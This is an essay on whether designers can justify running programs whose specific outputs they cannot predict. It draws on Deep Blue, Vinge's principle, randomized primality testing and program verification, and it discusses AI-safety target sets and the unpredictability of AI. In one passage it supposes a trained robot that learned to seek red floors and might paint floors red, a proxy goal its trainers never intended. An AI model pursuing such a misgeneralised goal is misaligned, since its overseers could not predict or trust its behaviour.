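# Whether designers can justify running systems whose specific outputs they cannot predict

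## What it means to know something about an output without knowing the output

A program's output is whatever it produces on one occasion, such as a number, a chess move, a diagnosis, a sentence or an action on a website. People mostly run programs to get an output they don't yet have, but they still expect something of it. When that expectation is justified, it amounts to knowledge of the program's behaviour, which is a belief about its outputs as a class. A person can hold such a belief without knowing any particular output. How much of this knowledge a designer can have, and how much a designer needs before running a system, are old questions about software. They become harder when nobody can follow the system's inner workings.

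Suppose a program multiplies two 20-digit numbers, say 31,415,926,535,897,932,384 and 27,182,818,284,590,452,353 (the opening digits of π and of e). Before running it, the user knows that the output will be their product. Any two 20-digit numbers have a product of 39 or 40 digits, and since 3.1416 times 2.7183 is about 8.54, this one has 39 digits and begins with 85. It ends in 2, because 4 times 3 is 12. The two numbers leave remainders of 7 and 6 when divided by 9, so their product leaves the same remainder as 7 times 6, which is 6. The user still won't know most of the digits until a person or machine does the full calculation, which takes about 400 single-digit multiplications by the school method.

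For practical purposes, knowing an output means having it in the form in which one will use it. One might object that the user already knows the output, because "the product of these two numbers" picks out exactly one number. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a similar puzzle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The largest known prime at the time was 2^43112609 − 1, and he asks why nobody can break the record by announcing "the first prime larger than that one". The phrase describes a single number that is certainly prime, and a program could find it in a bounded number of steps. He suggests the reason is that people have a fast method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1 but no comparably fast method that provably yields the next prime. By that test the 39-digit product already counts as known, since multiplication is fast, but a person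 who needs the digits for a calculation still has to get them. One can know a lot about Aaronson's next prime without having its digits: it is odd, it has no divisors but itself and 1, and by a theorem of Chebyshev it is less than twice the record prime.

### Herreshoff's rule

On 2 November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published an essay called "Building Something Smarter" on the blog Overcoming Bias. He quoted Marcello Herreshoff, a researcher who worked with him, as saying that people run a program only when they "know an important fact about the output" but don't know the output itself.

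Yudkowsky was answering readers who found it paradoxical that programmers could write a program that plays better chess than they do, as the programmers of IBM's Deep Blue had done. A programmer can't store a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. Even if there were few enough, the stored moves would be the programmer's own, so the program would play no better than the programmer. To get better moves, the programmer has to write a search, which goes through possible moves, rates them by some criterion, such as the estimated chance of winning, and picks the one with the highest rating. The programmer can then say in advance that the move will be good by that criterion, but not which move it will be, because anyone who could reliably predict the moves could play as well as the program.

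This holds for prediction across many positions, but even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Unpredictability also has no merit of its own. A program that picked legal moves at random would be harder to predict than a strong program, but it would lose. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than themselves, and he presents this as an impossibility result. Even if he is right, the result doesn't affect Yudkowsky's programmer, who has already given up predicting the specific move and believes only that it will be good.

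### Exceptions, and what survives them

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the blog, called the rule a fallacy. He wrote that people run programs to do things as well as to learn things, and gave the example of a short script that prints the numbers from 1 to 100 down the side of a page. Whoever writes it knows the output and runs it because a printer is faster and neater than a pen. He also listed programs that people run to occupy time, use up a computer's resources or overload a machine in an attack, where the output may be irrelevant or may not exist. Automation is also an important use of computers. Christopher Strachey opened Scientific American's *System Analysis and Programming* (1966) with a passage from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who measured the advance of civilisation by the number of important operations that people can perform without thinking about them.

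Another commenter, Silas Barta, defended the rule by proposing that someone printing the list does not know beforehand the sensation of looking at the printed page. He saw that the same defence applied to other cases. Someone who automates a farm and knows exactly how it will run still does not know "the sensation of subsisting for x more days", and Barta conceded that the rule "starts to sound vacuous at that point". He was right to concede this, because every action has some consequence that the agent has not yet felt. On this reading, the second half of the rule excludes nothing.

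Barta's second attempt was better. If the printer is low on ink, whether a smudged mark counts as a 9 depends on whether human readers will take it for one. A full description of the output therefore has to refer to those readers, so the programmer does not know everything about it. A third commenter answered with a few lines of C that specify what the machine is to print without mentioning readers. Tyler answered that "know" in the rule cannot mean "know with certainty", because then the half about knowing an important fact would fail as well. Tyler's argument is stronger than Barta's. The ink example does show a real uncertainty about whether the machinery will work, but people do not print lists to find that out.

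Tyler's cases all break the half of the rule about not knowing the output, but programs that people run purely to explore break the half about knowing something about it. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell in a grid is alive or dead. At every step a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Someone who scatters live cells at random and starts the program knows that each grid will follow from the last by these rules, but that is true of every pattern, so they know nothing specific to this one. One pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into still and repeating shapes. Yudkowsky himself remarks in *Complexity and Intelligence* that "small machines can unfold into whole universes". People run the Game of Life to see what happens,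 which is a good reason to run it.

Both halves of the rule, then, are false as a description of why people run programs. But when people run a program to get an answer they lack, and mean to rely on that answer, they normally believe something about it beforehand that makes it worth relying on. This narrower claim covers most of the cases that anyone worries about.

The rule can also serve as a standard of justification, and the exceptions do little to weaken it in that role. It then requires anyone who relies on an output, or lets it take effect in the world, to have good reason to believe that the output has the properties that matter for that use. Whoever wrote the counting script easily meets this standard. The person watching the Game of Life doesn't rely on the output, and the worst outcome is a dull pattern on a screen. If the same person connected an equally unfamiliar program to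 a bank account, curiosity would no longer be enough to justify running it. The important property may well be that the program will not empty the account.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on AI safety, state the standard in terms of a target set, the set of outcomes that count as acceptable. The set may be narrow or wide; it might contain every outcome in which the system does not lie to its operators. On their account, safety requires predicting whether the system's behaviour tends to stay inside the set. They agree that it does not require predicting each output, since that would defeat the purpose of having the system.

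### How much a known fact can cover

Beliefs about a system's outputs range from weak to strong. The strongest are about properties that every output has. For example, a mathematical proof can guarantee that a sorting program puts every list in order.

A weaker belief is that each output has the property with a stated probability. Some programs make random choices, and their designers can prove that the chance of a wrong answer is below, say, one in a million on any input. An average over many uses doesn't give this assurance for each input. If 1% of e-mails are in Welsh, a filter could sort 99% of all e-mails correctly and still get every Welsh one wrong. The 99% figure would be accurate but useless to a Welsh speaker. An average also depends on the mix of cases, so if the share of Welsh messages doubled, its accuracy would fall even though nobody had changed the filter.

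Someone may know even less than this and only hope that the output will be useful. A novelist who asks a program for plot ideas may not know how often it produces a good one. That hope would not be enough for a pilot, but it is enough for the novelist, who can throw the bad ideas away.

A belief can also apply to every output and still be too vague to help, such as the belief that a chatbot's next reply will consist of words. Even a modest belief may be hard to establish. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter on the risks of artificial intelligence, gives the example of a bridge that engineers rate for vehicles of at least 30 tons. They need not work out the exact load at which it would fail, but they may need much of the same theory to assert even the vaguer figure rigorously.

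### Where the knowledge comes from

Whether a designer knew enough to run a system depends on what the designer knew about its outputs in advance, the grounds for that knowledge, and the range of situations in which those grounds held.

With ordinary software, what designers know about an output usually comes from understanding the design. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Yudkowsky argues that engineers can still build chips that multiply because they deliberately choose designs they can understand. *Design, implement and verify*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, extends the point to software: programmers work out why a program will do what they want as they write it, rather than trying to prove this about an arbitrary program.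 Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about calculators in response to a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, who had shown that no single algorithm can decide for every program and every input whether the program is safe to run. A parallel proof applies to whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless suspect that prediction fails for highly intelligent systems. They argue that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will come out before it has deliberated. If a simple method could predict whether the system would stay inside the target set, the system could apply the method to itself and learn the result early. They conclude that no such method exists. The weak point is the step from not knowing the whole result of a deliberation to not knowing one property of it.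 A cook who has not yet decided between pasta and ratatouille can still be quite sure of not serving poison. The argument also requires certainty, which designers of bridges and medicines work without.

Designers of a neural network have much less to reason from. A network is also a program, but its behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, called weights, that no programmer wrote. The network turns its input, such as a photograph, into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. For example, if a unit receives 0.5 and 2, and its weights are 3 and −1, the sum is −0.5. A common rule turns any negative sum into 0, so the unit would pass on 0. The last layer produces the output.

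Training sets a network's weights, usually starting from random values. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this, often many millions of times. People still do much of the work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks stresses that the engineers behind every successful application have analysed the problem carefully, chosen and combined their methods, and sometimes spent months collecting the right data. But training determines the weights, using the procedure and examples the engineers chose.

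The learned network is opaque in the sense that no person can follow all the steps from its input to its output. Engineers know the arithmetic of every unit and the whole training method, so some critics object to calling the network mysterious. But engineers generally cannot say why these particular weights give right answers, or on which inputs they will give wrong ones. Knowing the aim of the training is not enough to predict this either. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a goal written into a system by hand would let people predict its behaviour, but point out that training supplies only a measure of error on the examples. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to seek out red floors, and may start painting floors red if someone gives it paint.

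People have long disagreed about whether to trust such a system. *Search versus design*, another LessWrong essay, sets out the case for demanding an explanation. When the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft, it relies on flight tests and also on the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works. A product of automated search comes with no such account. A commenter in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* observed, however, that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people do not understand and that outperform the alternatives. In 2006, Yudkowsky compared the early hope that trained networks would turn out intelligent to alchemy, complaining that it lacked grounds. The networks have since done far more than that comparison would lead anyone to expect, but this does not show that the hope was justified when people held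 it.

Designers of learned networks mostly offer a track record, the observed results of many past uses or tests, instead of an explanation. Yudkowsky gave testing a small role in "Building Something Smarter". He calculated that if an engineer tests four promising designs and keeps the best, the test contributes at most two bits of information, or two yes-or-no answers, and the rest must come from the engineer's prior thought. He added that it is possible to get a "pretty damn good idea" of what will work before trying it. One commenter replied that a car designer's prior thought depends on a great many tests of materials, friction and air resistance, most of them done by other people. In a later thread on the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Building Something Smarter*, a reader noted that a good idea falls short of knowledge, and that engineers also test to find out whether their best attempt is good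 enough to trust. For a learned network, this second use of testing matters most, because the prior thought went into the training method and reveals little about the particular weights.

A track record covers only the situations that produced it. For example, many programs store whole numbers in 64 binary digits, which limits them to values up to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Such a program will pass every multiplication test on numbers of up to nine digits, because every product fits. From ten digits on, some products are too large, and in several common languages the program then drops the excess and prints a wrong number without warning. It would fail on the two 20-digit numbers above because neither fits. Anyone who reads the code can find the exact limit, but a learned network may have similar limits that can't be found by reading its code.

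## Deep Blue: a known aim and unknown moves

Unlike a learned network, the chess machine Deep Blue got both its aim and its method from people. Engineers at IBM wrote its program and designed its chips. In May 1997 it played a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The engineers could explain how it chose its moves but couldn't predict them.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program lists the legal moves in the current position, usually about 35. The opponent has about 35 replies to each move, and each reply leads to further positions. This branching structure is called the game tree. No computer can follow every branch to the end of the game, so the program stops after a certain number of moves and estimates how good each resulting position is for its own side.

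Programmers call the formula for this estimate the evaluation function. A simple one counts 1 for each pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for the queen, subtracts the opponent's total, and adjusts the result for features such as an exposed king. Deep Blue's function was much more detailed. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, one of the machine's makers, recalled that the 1997 chips could recognise perhaps 8,000 patterns. The team first set the patterns' values from experience, then changed them after watching the machine play.

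The program then works back from the estimates to a move, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose it must choose between moves A and B and looks one reply ahead. After A, one reply leaves the program three pawns ahead and another leaves it one pawn behind. After B, the replies leave it either one pawn or half a pawn ahead. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the program, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5. The program plays B, even though A could lead to the best of the four positions. This method is called minimax search because one side maximises the value and the other minimises it. To look further ahead, the program repeats the same step at every level of the tree.

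A full search soon becomes too slow. Eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, the tree has 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, final positions. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) gives Deep Blue's average speed as 200 million positions a second. At that speed, searching the full tree would take over three hours. But much of the tree cannot affect the choice. Once the program has scored B at +0.5 and found a reply to A that leaves it a pawn behind, it can drop A without examining the other replies. This shortcut, alpha-beta search, gives the same value as the full search. According to Campbell, a program like Deep Blue could look eight moves ahead in about two seconds, though the last extra move of depth might take two minutes.

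### What its makers knew before the match

The team knew from the design that, as long as the machine worked as intended, every move Deep Blue made would be legal and would be the one its search rated highest in the time available. They also knew what made a rating high, because they had chosen the values.

But the ratings were only estimates, and a highly rated move could still be bad, so the team tested how well the machine played. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), came in daily to play against it and reported suspicious moves, including ones it had considered but not played. The team also reran a large set of test positions to check that changes had not broken anything. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that chess programs were "surprisingly robust". Even with terrible errors in the code, they usually played reasonably, since the search still looked for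 ways to win material.

The team could not tell from any of this whether Deep Blue would beat Kasparov. *Deep Blue System Overview*, by Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, set out plans for a machine of world-championship level but still treated reaching that level as an open question. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Under the chess rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. By this formula, two points out of six is what one would expect from a player rated about 120 points below Kasparov. The team had since improved the machine, but Kasparov had improved too. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, his rating before the rematch was 2820, his highest up to then.

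Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth in 19 moves, winning the match 3½–2½. Six games are too few to show which was the stronger player, and a win for Kasparov in the sixth would have reversed the score.

The team's knowledge also applied only to chess. Campbell remarked that if someone changed how pawns move, even slightly, a grandmaster would adapt, but Deep Blue would stop working until someone reprogrammed it.

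### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would do, an author would have to be as intelligent as the character. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI and mathematics, extends Yudkowsky's argument about chess programmers to all agents. In its general form, the argument is that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

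A reader of the article objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's move by working through its calculations on paper. This is right in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions in a three-minute move. A person who evaluated one position a minute without sleeping would need about 68,000 years. The principle is about predicting moves without a machine's help and in time to be useful. It does not hold for simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people can learn perfect play and no program can surprise them.

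Yudkowsky pointed out that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps toward it are not. In an essay of October 2008, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had started from another part of town. For this he needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, can drive, and knows the city. Similarly, he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because he plays too weakly to tell them apart, but he expects Kasparov to win because he believes Kasparov is the better player.

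The rating formula shows how strong such a forecast can be. Hoekenga puts the median American tournament player at about 1200, which is 1,620 points below Kasparov's rating in 1997. The formula predicts that this player would score about one point in 11,000 games against Kasparov. The exact figure means little, since few people test ratings over such a gap, but an amateur would be foolish to bet on winning. Arbital describes this as becoming less sure of the moves and more sure of the outcome as the player gets stronger. That is correct for Deep Blue against an amateur, but when it played Kasparov, its makers knew it was trying to win and could not be confident that it would.

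### RandomBlue

A forecast of a game's result need not be a summary of forecasts of its individual moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an example adapted from one Yudkowsky gave about Kasparov.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, a club player writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. Her forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning that moves she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. She can achieve this even if she knows nothing about chess strategy, for example by giving each move 5% when there are 20 legal moves. If she knows some strategy, she will give higher probabilities to moves that look strong. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a player that picks each move at random according to her probabilities. In any position, her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents.

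Suppose that in every position one move appears to throw away the queen, and she gives Deep Blue a 2% chance of playing it. In 98 positions out of 100 the move is a blunder, and in the other two it is a sacrifice that wins. Deep Blue plays it only in those two, so her 2% is accurate. RandomBlue plays it equally often but at random, so it is nearly always a mistake. RandomBlue therefore has about a 2% chance of blundering this way on each move, and about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 40 moves (1 − 0.98^40). It will also play many second-rate moves. If she gives 60% each time to the move she thinks most likely, the chance that RandomBlue plays that move 40 times in a row is less than one in 700 million.

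She should therefore expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. When Deep Blue makes a move she gave a 2% chance, it has probably found something she missed, and her prospects are worse than she thought. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake that helps her.

A reader of Yudkowsky's version objected that the forecaster should have given zero probability to a terrible move that the champion would never make. She should, if she could recognise the move as terrible. She gives the queen move a 2% probability because she can't tell the two winning sacrifices from the 98 blunders.

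Strictly speaking, her beliefs are inconsistent. Given how she will play, the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of her opponent's moves. If she could calculate this for every possible game and add up the probabilities of the games she wins, she would get the same chance of winning against both opponents, but nobody can do that calculation. She has more reason to trust her forecast of the result, which rests on Deep Blue's design and past games, than thousands of separate guesses about moves she doesn't understand.

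### Predictable results without an aim

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that there was anything special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and no intelligence guides it there. Another made the same point about coin tosses. In 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time, although no single toss is predictable.

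These cases do show that a predictable result need not come from an aim. But anyone can work out the expected total for the coins from the odds of each toss, and that total would not change if a random-number program with the same odds replaced the coin. Replacing Deep Blue with RandomBlue changes the expected result completely. A commenter similarly replied that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball ends up, while the chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to tell who wins. Also, if someone blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds the road closed takes another road to the airport.

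Richard Kennaway, another commenter, compared Yudkowsky's friend at the wheel to a thermostat. If Kennaway sets it to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature for a long time ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He rightly saw nothing strange in this, since every control system acts in whatever way brings about its set result. The comparison fits the driver well but Deep Blue less well. Kennaway can't predict the thermostat's next action because he doesn't know the coming weather, but once he reads the thermometer he knows what it will do. A chess player sees the whole board and still can't predict Deep Blue's move, because the calculation is too hard.

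The thermostat also shows that such forecasts hold only within limits. If a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside, a 2,000-watt heater can hold it at 20°C only while the outdoor temperature stays above freezing. On a colder day, the room will not stay at 20°C, even though the thermostat's aim is the same.

Followers of Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch raise a more philosophical objection. Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because fully predicting tomorrow's discovery would mean making it today. In an online debate about advanced AI, one of his followers denied that chess was a counterexample, saying that chess programs only do sums and create no new knowledge. His opponent replied that the point also holds for a human player, since people can know that Kasparov will beat them without knowing the ideas he will use.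 The follower granted that people can predict small amounts of new knowledge in narrow fields, as when a writer knows she will finish a book before she has worked out the whole plot.

Conceding this means giving up the general claim. Popper's argument has the same form as Vinge's principle. It rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not knowing some of its properties. The objection still has some force outside games. In chess the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a forecaster knows which results are possible, while someone forecasting what a research laboratory will invent in the next 30 years does not.

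### Knowing the goal and knowing the steps

Yampolskiy argues that no person can predict every decision of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its final goals. He proves this by contradiction. A person who could predict every decision could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. He accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

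As an argument about specific steps, this restates Vinge's principle, with the same exception for anyone who has unlimited time. The proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's further conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. The makers of Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe that every move would be legal, and legality applies to each step as well as to the outcome. Yampolskiy would need a further argument to show that safety can never be a property of this kind.

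He makes a better argument when he writes that there are endlessly many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. This hardly matters in chess, where any legal route to checkmate is acceptable, but it matters a great deal on the way to the airport. A friend who drives along the pavement and through red lights may well get Yudkowsky there on time, and Yudkowsky could have predicted that from the friend's aim and ability alone. But before getting into the car, he also needs to know something about how the friend drives.

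### A brilliant move or a fault

Near the end of the first game in 1997, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move that baffled Kasparov's team. Campbell recalled on UA Little Rock Public Radio (2014) that the machine had been calculating how to hold out as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different move. He had already told the statistician Nate Silver, for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), that a bug caused the move. *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* (Coldewey) reports that the engineers believed they had fixed the bug. Silver's theory, quoted by Boyd (2015), is that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence" and lost his confidence.

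The evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others. Campbell helped build Deep Blue and has described the bug more than once, so there is little reason to doubt that the move came from a fault. Accounts of what triggered it differ. Coldewey writes that Deep Blue moved at random when cornered, while TIME reports that it did so when it had too many options and no clear preference. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says that a glitch kept it from selecting a move it had analysed. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a chess programmer asked who would ever program an engine to pick a random move. Perhaps nobody would do so on purpose, but a bug could make an engine do this unintentionally.

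The bug's effect on Kasparov is the weakest part of the story. Campbell said only that the bug "may have" misled him. Kasparov rejects the story in his own book on the match, which Collins (2017) reviews in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*. Kasparov writes that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do in lost positions, and that losing the second game hurt him far more. He was writing twenty years later and had his pride to consider, but nobody else is better placed to know how the move affected him.

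In the second game, Kasparov offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, and Deep Blue declined it. He began to suspect that a human had helped the machine and demanded printouts of its analysis, which IBM refused to hand over during the match. Campbell said in 2005 that newer programs could find practically every move Deep Blue had played, given enough time. If Kasparov's account is right, he correctly attributed the rook move to a computer's failing but mistook some sound moves for signs of cheating.

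The RandomBlue example assumed that the observer already knew which opponent she faced, but someone watching a real machine can't tell from a surprising move alone whether it has malfunctioned. The probability that the move is good depends on how often good search and faults each produce such moves. Suppose that good search produces a move that looks absurd to an expert once in 50 moves, and that faults produce one once in 1,000. Then about 95% of the absurd-looking moves are good. If faults instead produced one once in 20 moves, as they might in an early version of the program, only about 29% would be good. Campbell's experience fits this. The team often investigated a move that "had" to be a bug and found that every alternative was worse. As they removed errors and the programs grew stronger, strange moves became "almost always" good ones.

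The team could also see which lines the machine had considered, search the position more deeply, and trace a bad move to the search or the evaluation. Kasparov could see only the board. Hoekenga writes that the printouts he later received disappointed him because they showed which lines the machine had considered but not why it had preferred one.

Trusting a strong opponent can also mislead. Kasparov resigned the second game, but people following on the internet showed the next day that he could probably have drawn it by giving check repeatedly. Collins reports that Kasparov had not been looking for chances he thought a computer would have spotted. The club player reasons about Deep Blue in the same way, and the reasoning is usually sound, but it failed Kasparov because Deep Blue had missed the draw too.

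### How much came from testing

Yudkowsky claims that testing four designs adds at most two bits of information to what the engineer had already worked out. By the same arithmetic, testing a million random programs would add only about 20 bits, and almost certainly none of the programs would play chess, so nobody could have built Deep Blue by blind trial.

The two-bit figure covers only the final choice among finished designs, but Deep Blue's makers ran tests throughout development. If they had tried just two values for each of 8,000 patterns and kept the better one each time, the tests could have supplied up to 8,000 bits. The number of bits also doesn't measure how important a choice is. Two bits can identify the only one of four bridge designs that wouldn't collapse.

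The history of computer chess further supports the reply that an engineer's prior thought rests on earlier tests, many of them done by other people. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described programs that examine every possible move to a fixed depth and judged them slow and impractical. In the 1970s the programmers David Slate and Larry Atkin tried the method anyway, and Campbell recalled that it beat their own carefully engineered, knowledge-based program. A few years later the machine Belle, which searched deeply with little chess knowledge, won a playoff for the world computer championship against one of the last programs that looked only at selected moves. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search makes up for a lack of knowledge. Ken Thompson's design for Belle became the basis of the chip in Deep Blue's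 predecessor. Reasoning had suggested that searching every move was impractical, and it took a series of results to change what a sensible engineer would try.

People still had to interpret those results. When Benjamin reported a stupid move, the search or the evaluation might be at fault, or the move might be good and Benjamin wrong. Campbell spent most of his time finding out which. In the 1996 match, for example, the results of six games with three possible outcomes each could provide at most 9.5 bits of information, but the team learned from the games themselves which flaws to repair. For the rematch, they added several thousand patterns to the chips.

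## Primality tests and proof checkers: guarantees that cover every output

Deep Blue's makers could be certain that its moves would be legal, but they needed testing and judgement to learn whether the moves were good. For some programs, designers can be certain that the outputs are right, or can put an exact limit on the chance of error, without predicting any specific output. They can either prove the guarantee before anyone runs the program or check each output before anyone relies on it.

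### The Miller–Rabin test

A prime number has no divisors except itself and 1, and every other whole number above 1 is composite. Encryption programs need primes hundreds of digits long. Trying every possible divisor of such a number would take longer than the age of the universe, so these programs commonly use a test that Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin modified in 1980. The test returns either "composite", which is always correct, or "probably prime".

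The test uses two facts about any prime n. If a is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. And if the square of such a number leaves remainder 1, the number is either 1 or n − 1. Both facts can fail when n is composite. The second fails for 15, for example, because 4 squared is 16, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15, although 4 is neither 1 nor 14.

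To test whether 221 is prime, the program subtracts 1 and halves the result until it reaches an odd number, which gives 220, 110 and 55. It then picks a random base a from 2 to 219 and finds the remainders of a^55 and a^110 on division by 221. If 221 were prime, a^220 would leave remainder 1. Since a^220 is the square of a^110, the remainder of a^110 would have to be 1 or 220. If it were 1, the remainder of a^55 would also have to be 1 or 220, for the same reason. So if 221 were prime, every base would leave a remainder of 1 or 220 for a^55, or 220 for a^110. A base that does neither proves that 221 is composite.

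With base 174, the remainders are 47 and then 220. These are consistent with 221 being prime, so this base doesn't show that it is composite. With base 137, the remainders are 188 and then 205, which would be impossible if 221 were prime, so 221 is composite. It is 13 times 17, although the calculation doesn't reveal these factors.

Only four of the 218 possible bases (21, 47, 174 and 200) fail to show that 221 is composite, so a random base fails about 1.8% of the time. The failure rate is higher for some other composites, but mathematicians have proved that it is never more than a quarter. If the program picks k bases independently, a composite passes every round with probability at most 4^−k, which is about 9 in 10^13 for 20 rounds.

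This guarantee covers each input separately, unlike the average accuracy of the filter that got every Welsh e-mail wrong. The chance of error in the Miller–Rabin test comes from the program's random choice of bases, so the limit holds even if an adversary picks the number, as long as the adversary can't predict the bases. A program that always used base 2 would lack this protection and would accept 2,047, which is 23 times 89, as prime every time.

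The figure of 9 in 10^13 is an upper limit on the chance that a composite number passes 20 rounds. The chance that a number which has passed is composite can be very different, because it also depends on which numbers are tested. If someone tests only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the program runs.

Suppose a program looks for primes among random odd numbers of about 308 digits. About one in 355 is prime, so there are 354 composites for each prime. After one round, the guarantee allows up to a quarter of those composites, or about 88, to pass along with the prime, so up to 99% of the numbers that pass could be composite. After 20 rounds, that limit falls to about 3 in 10^10. The true figures are much lower, because most composites fail with far more than three quarters of the bases, but how far to trust a number that passed still depends on how it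 was chosen.

### Programs that people can reason about

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, argued that programmers should be able to show that their programs are correct. He described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its users still needed it to get every possible multiplication right, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

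Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish the correctness of such a device while treating it as a black box. Testing a sample can reveal errors but can't show that there are none. Establishing correctness requires knowledge of the device's structure, so programmers have to write programs whose structure makes this possible. This becomes more important as programs grow. If each of 1,000 parts independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole program has only a 37% chance.

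In one of his examples, a program halves a number D and then, if D is no larger than another number R, subtracts D from R. Suppose R starts out at least 0 and less than D. After the halving, R is less than twice the new value of D. If R is at least D, the subtraction brings it below D without making it negative. Otherwise, it is already below D. So R is again at least 0 and less than D, and this stays true however many times the program repeats these two steps.

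A programmer can use these steps to find remainders. To divide 100 by 7, she sets R to 100 and D to 112, which is 7 doubled four times. After four repetitions, D is back to 7. Without following the calculation, she knows that R is now between 0 and 6 and that the program has only subtracted multiples of 7 from 100, so R must be the remainder. The remainder is 2, but she didn't need to know that, and the same argument works for numbers with a thousand digits.

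Dijkstra did not expect programmers to write out a proof for every simple loop. He admitted that the "pomp and length" of one of his own proofs infuriated him. He thought a programmer who finds a familiar construction obviously correct is relying on something like a theorem that she once convinced herself of and can reuse.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that this misunderstands why people believe proofs. A proof can be wrong, and Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, find other proofs and use the result elsewhere. Proofs about programs, they thought, are so long and dull that nobody will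 do this for them. They also doubted that machines could do the checking, and predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never report that a real program was correct.

That prediction was wrong. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof didn't have to interest people, because a machine checked it. But even with a machine-checked proof, somebody still has to judge whether the specification is the right one, as De Millo and colleagues argued.

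### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem also sets a mathematical limit on automatic verification. No procedure can always tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies, and the same is true of any other property of what programs do (as opposed to how their code looks), as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

To see why, suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program squares numbers. Someone who wanted to know whether a program P ever finishes could write a new program that runs P and then squares whatever number the user typed in. The new program squares numbers only if P finishes, so applying the procedure to it would settle whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

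Despite the theorem, designers can still prove things about programs they have built for the purpose, such as the remainder program above, and they can avoid the limit in several ways. They can use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, so that the program always finishes. They can require programmers to supply a proof with each program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Or they can reject every program that their tool can't settle, which excludes some good programs but never accepts a bad one.

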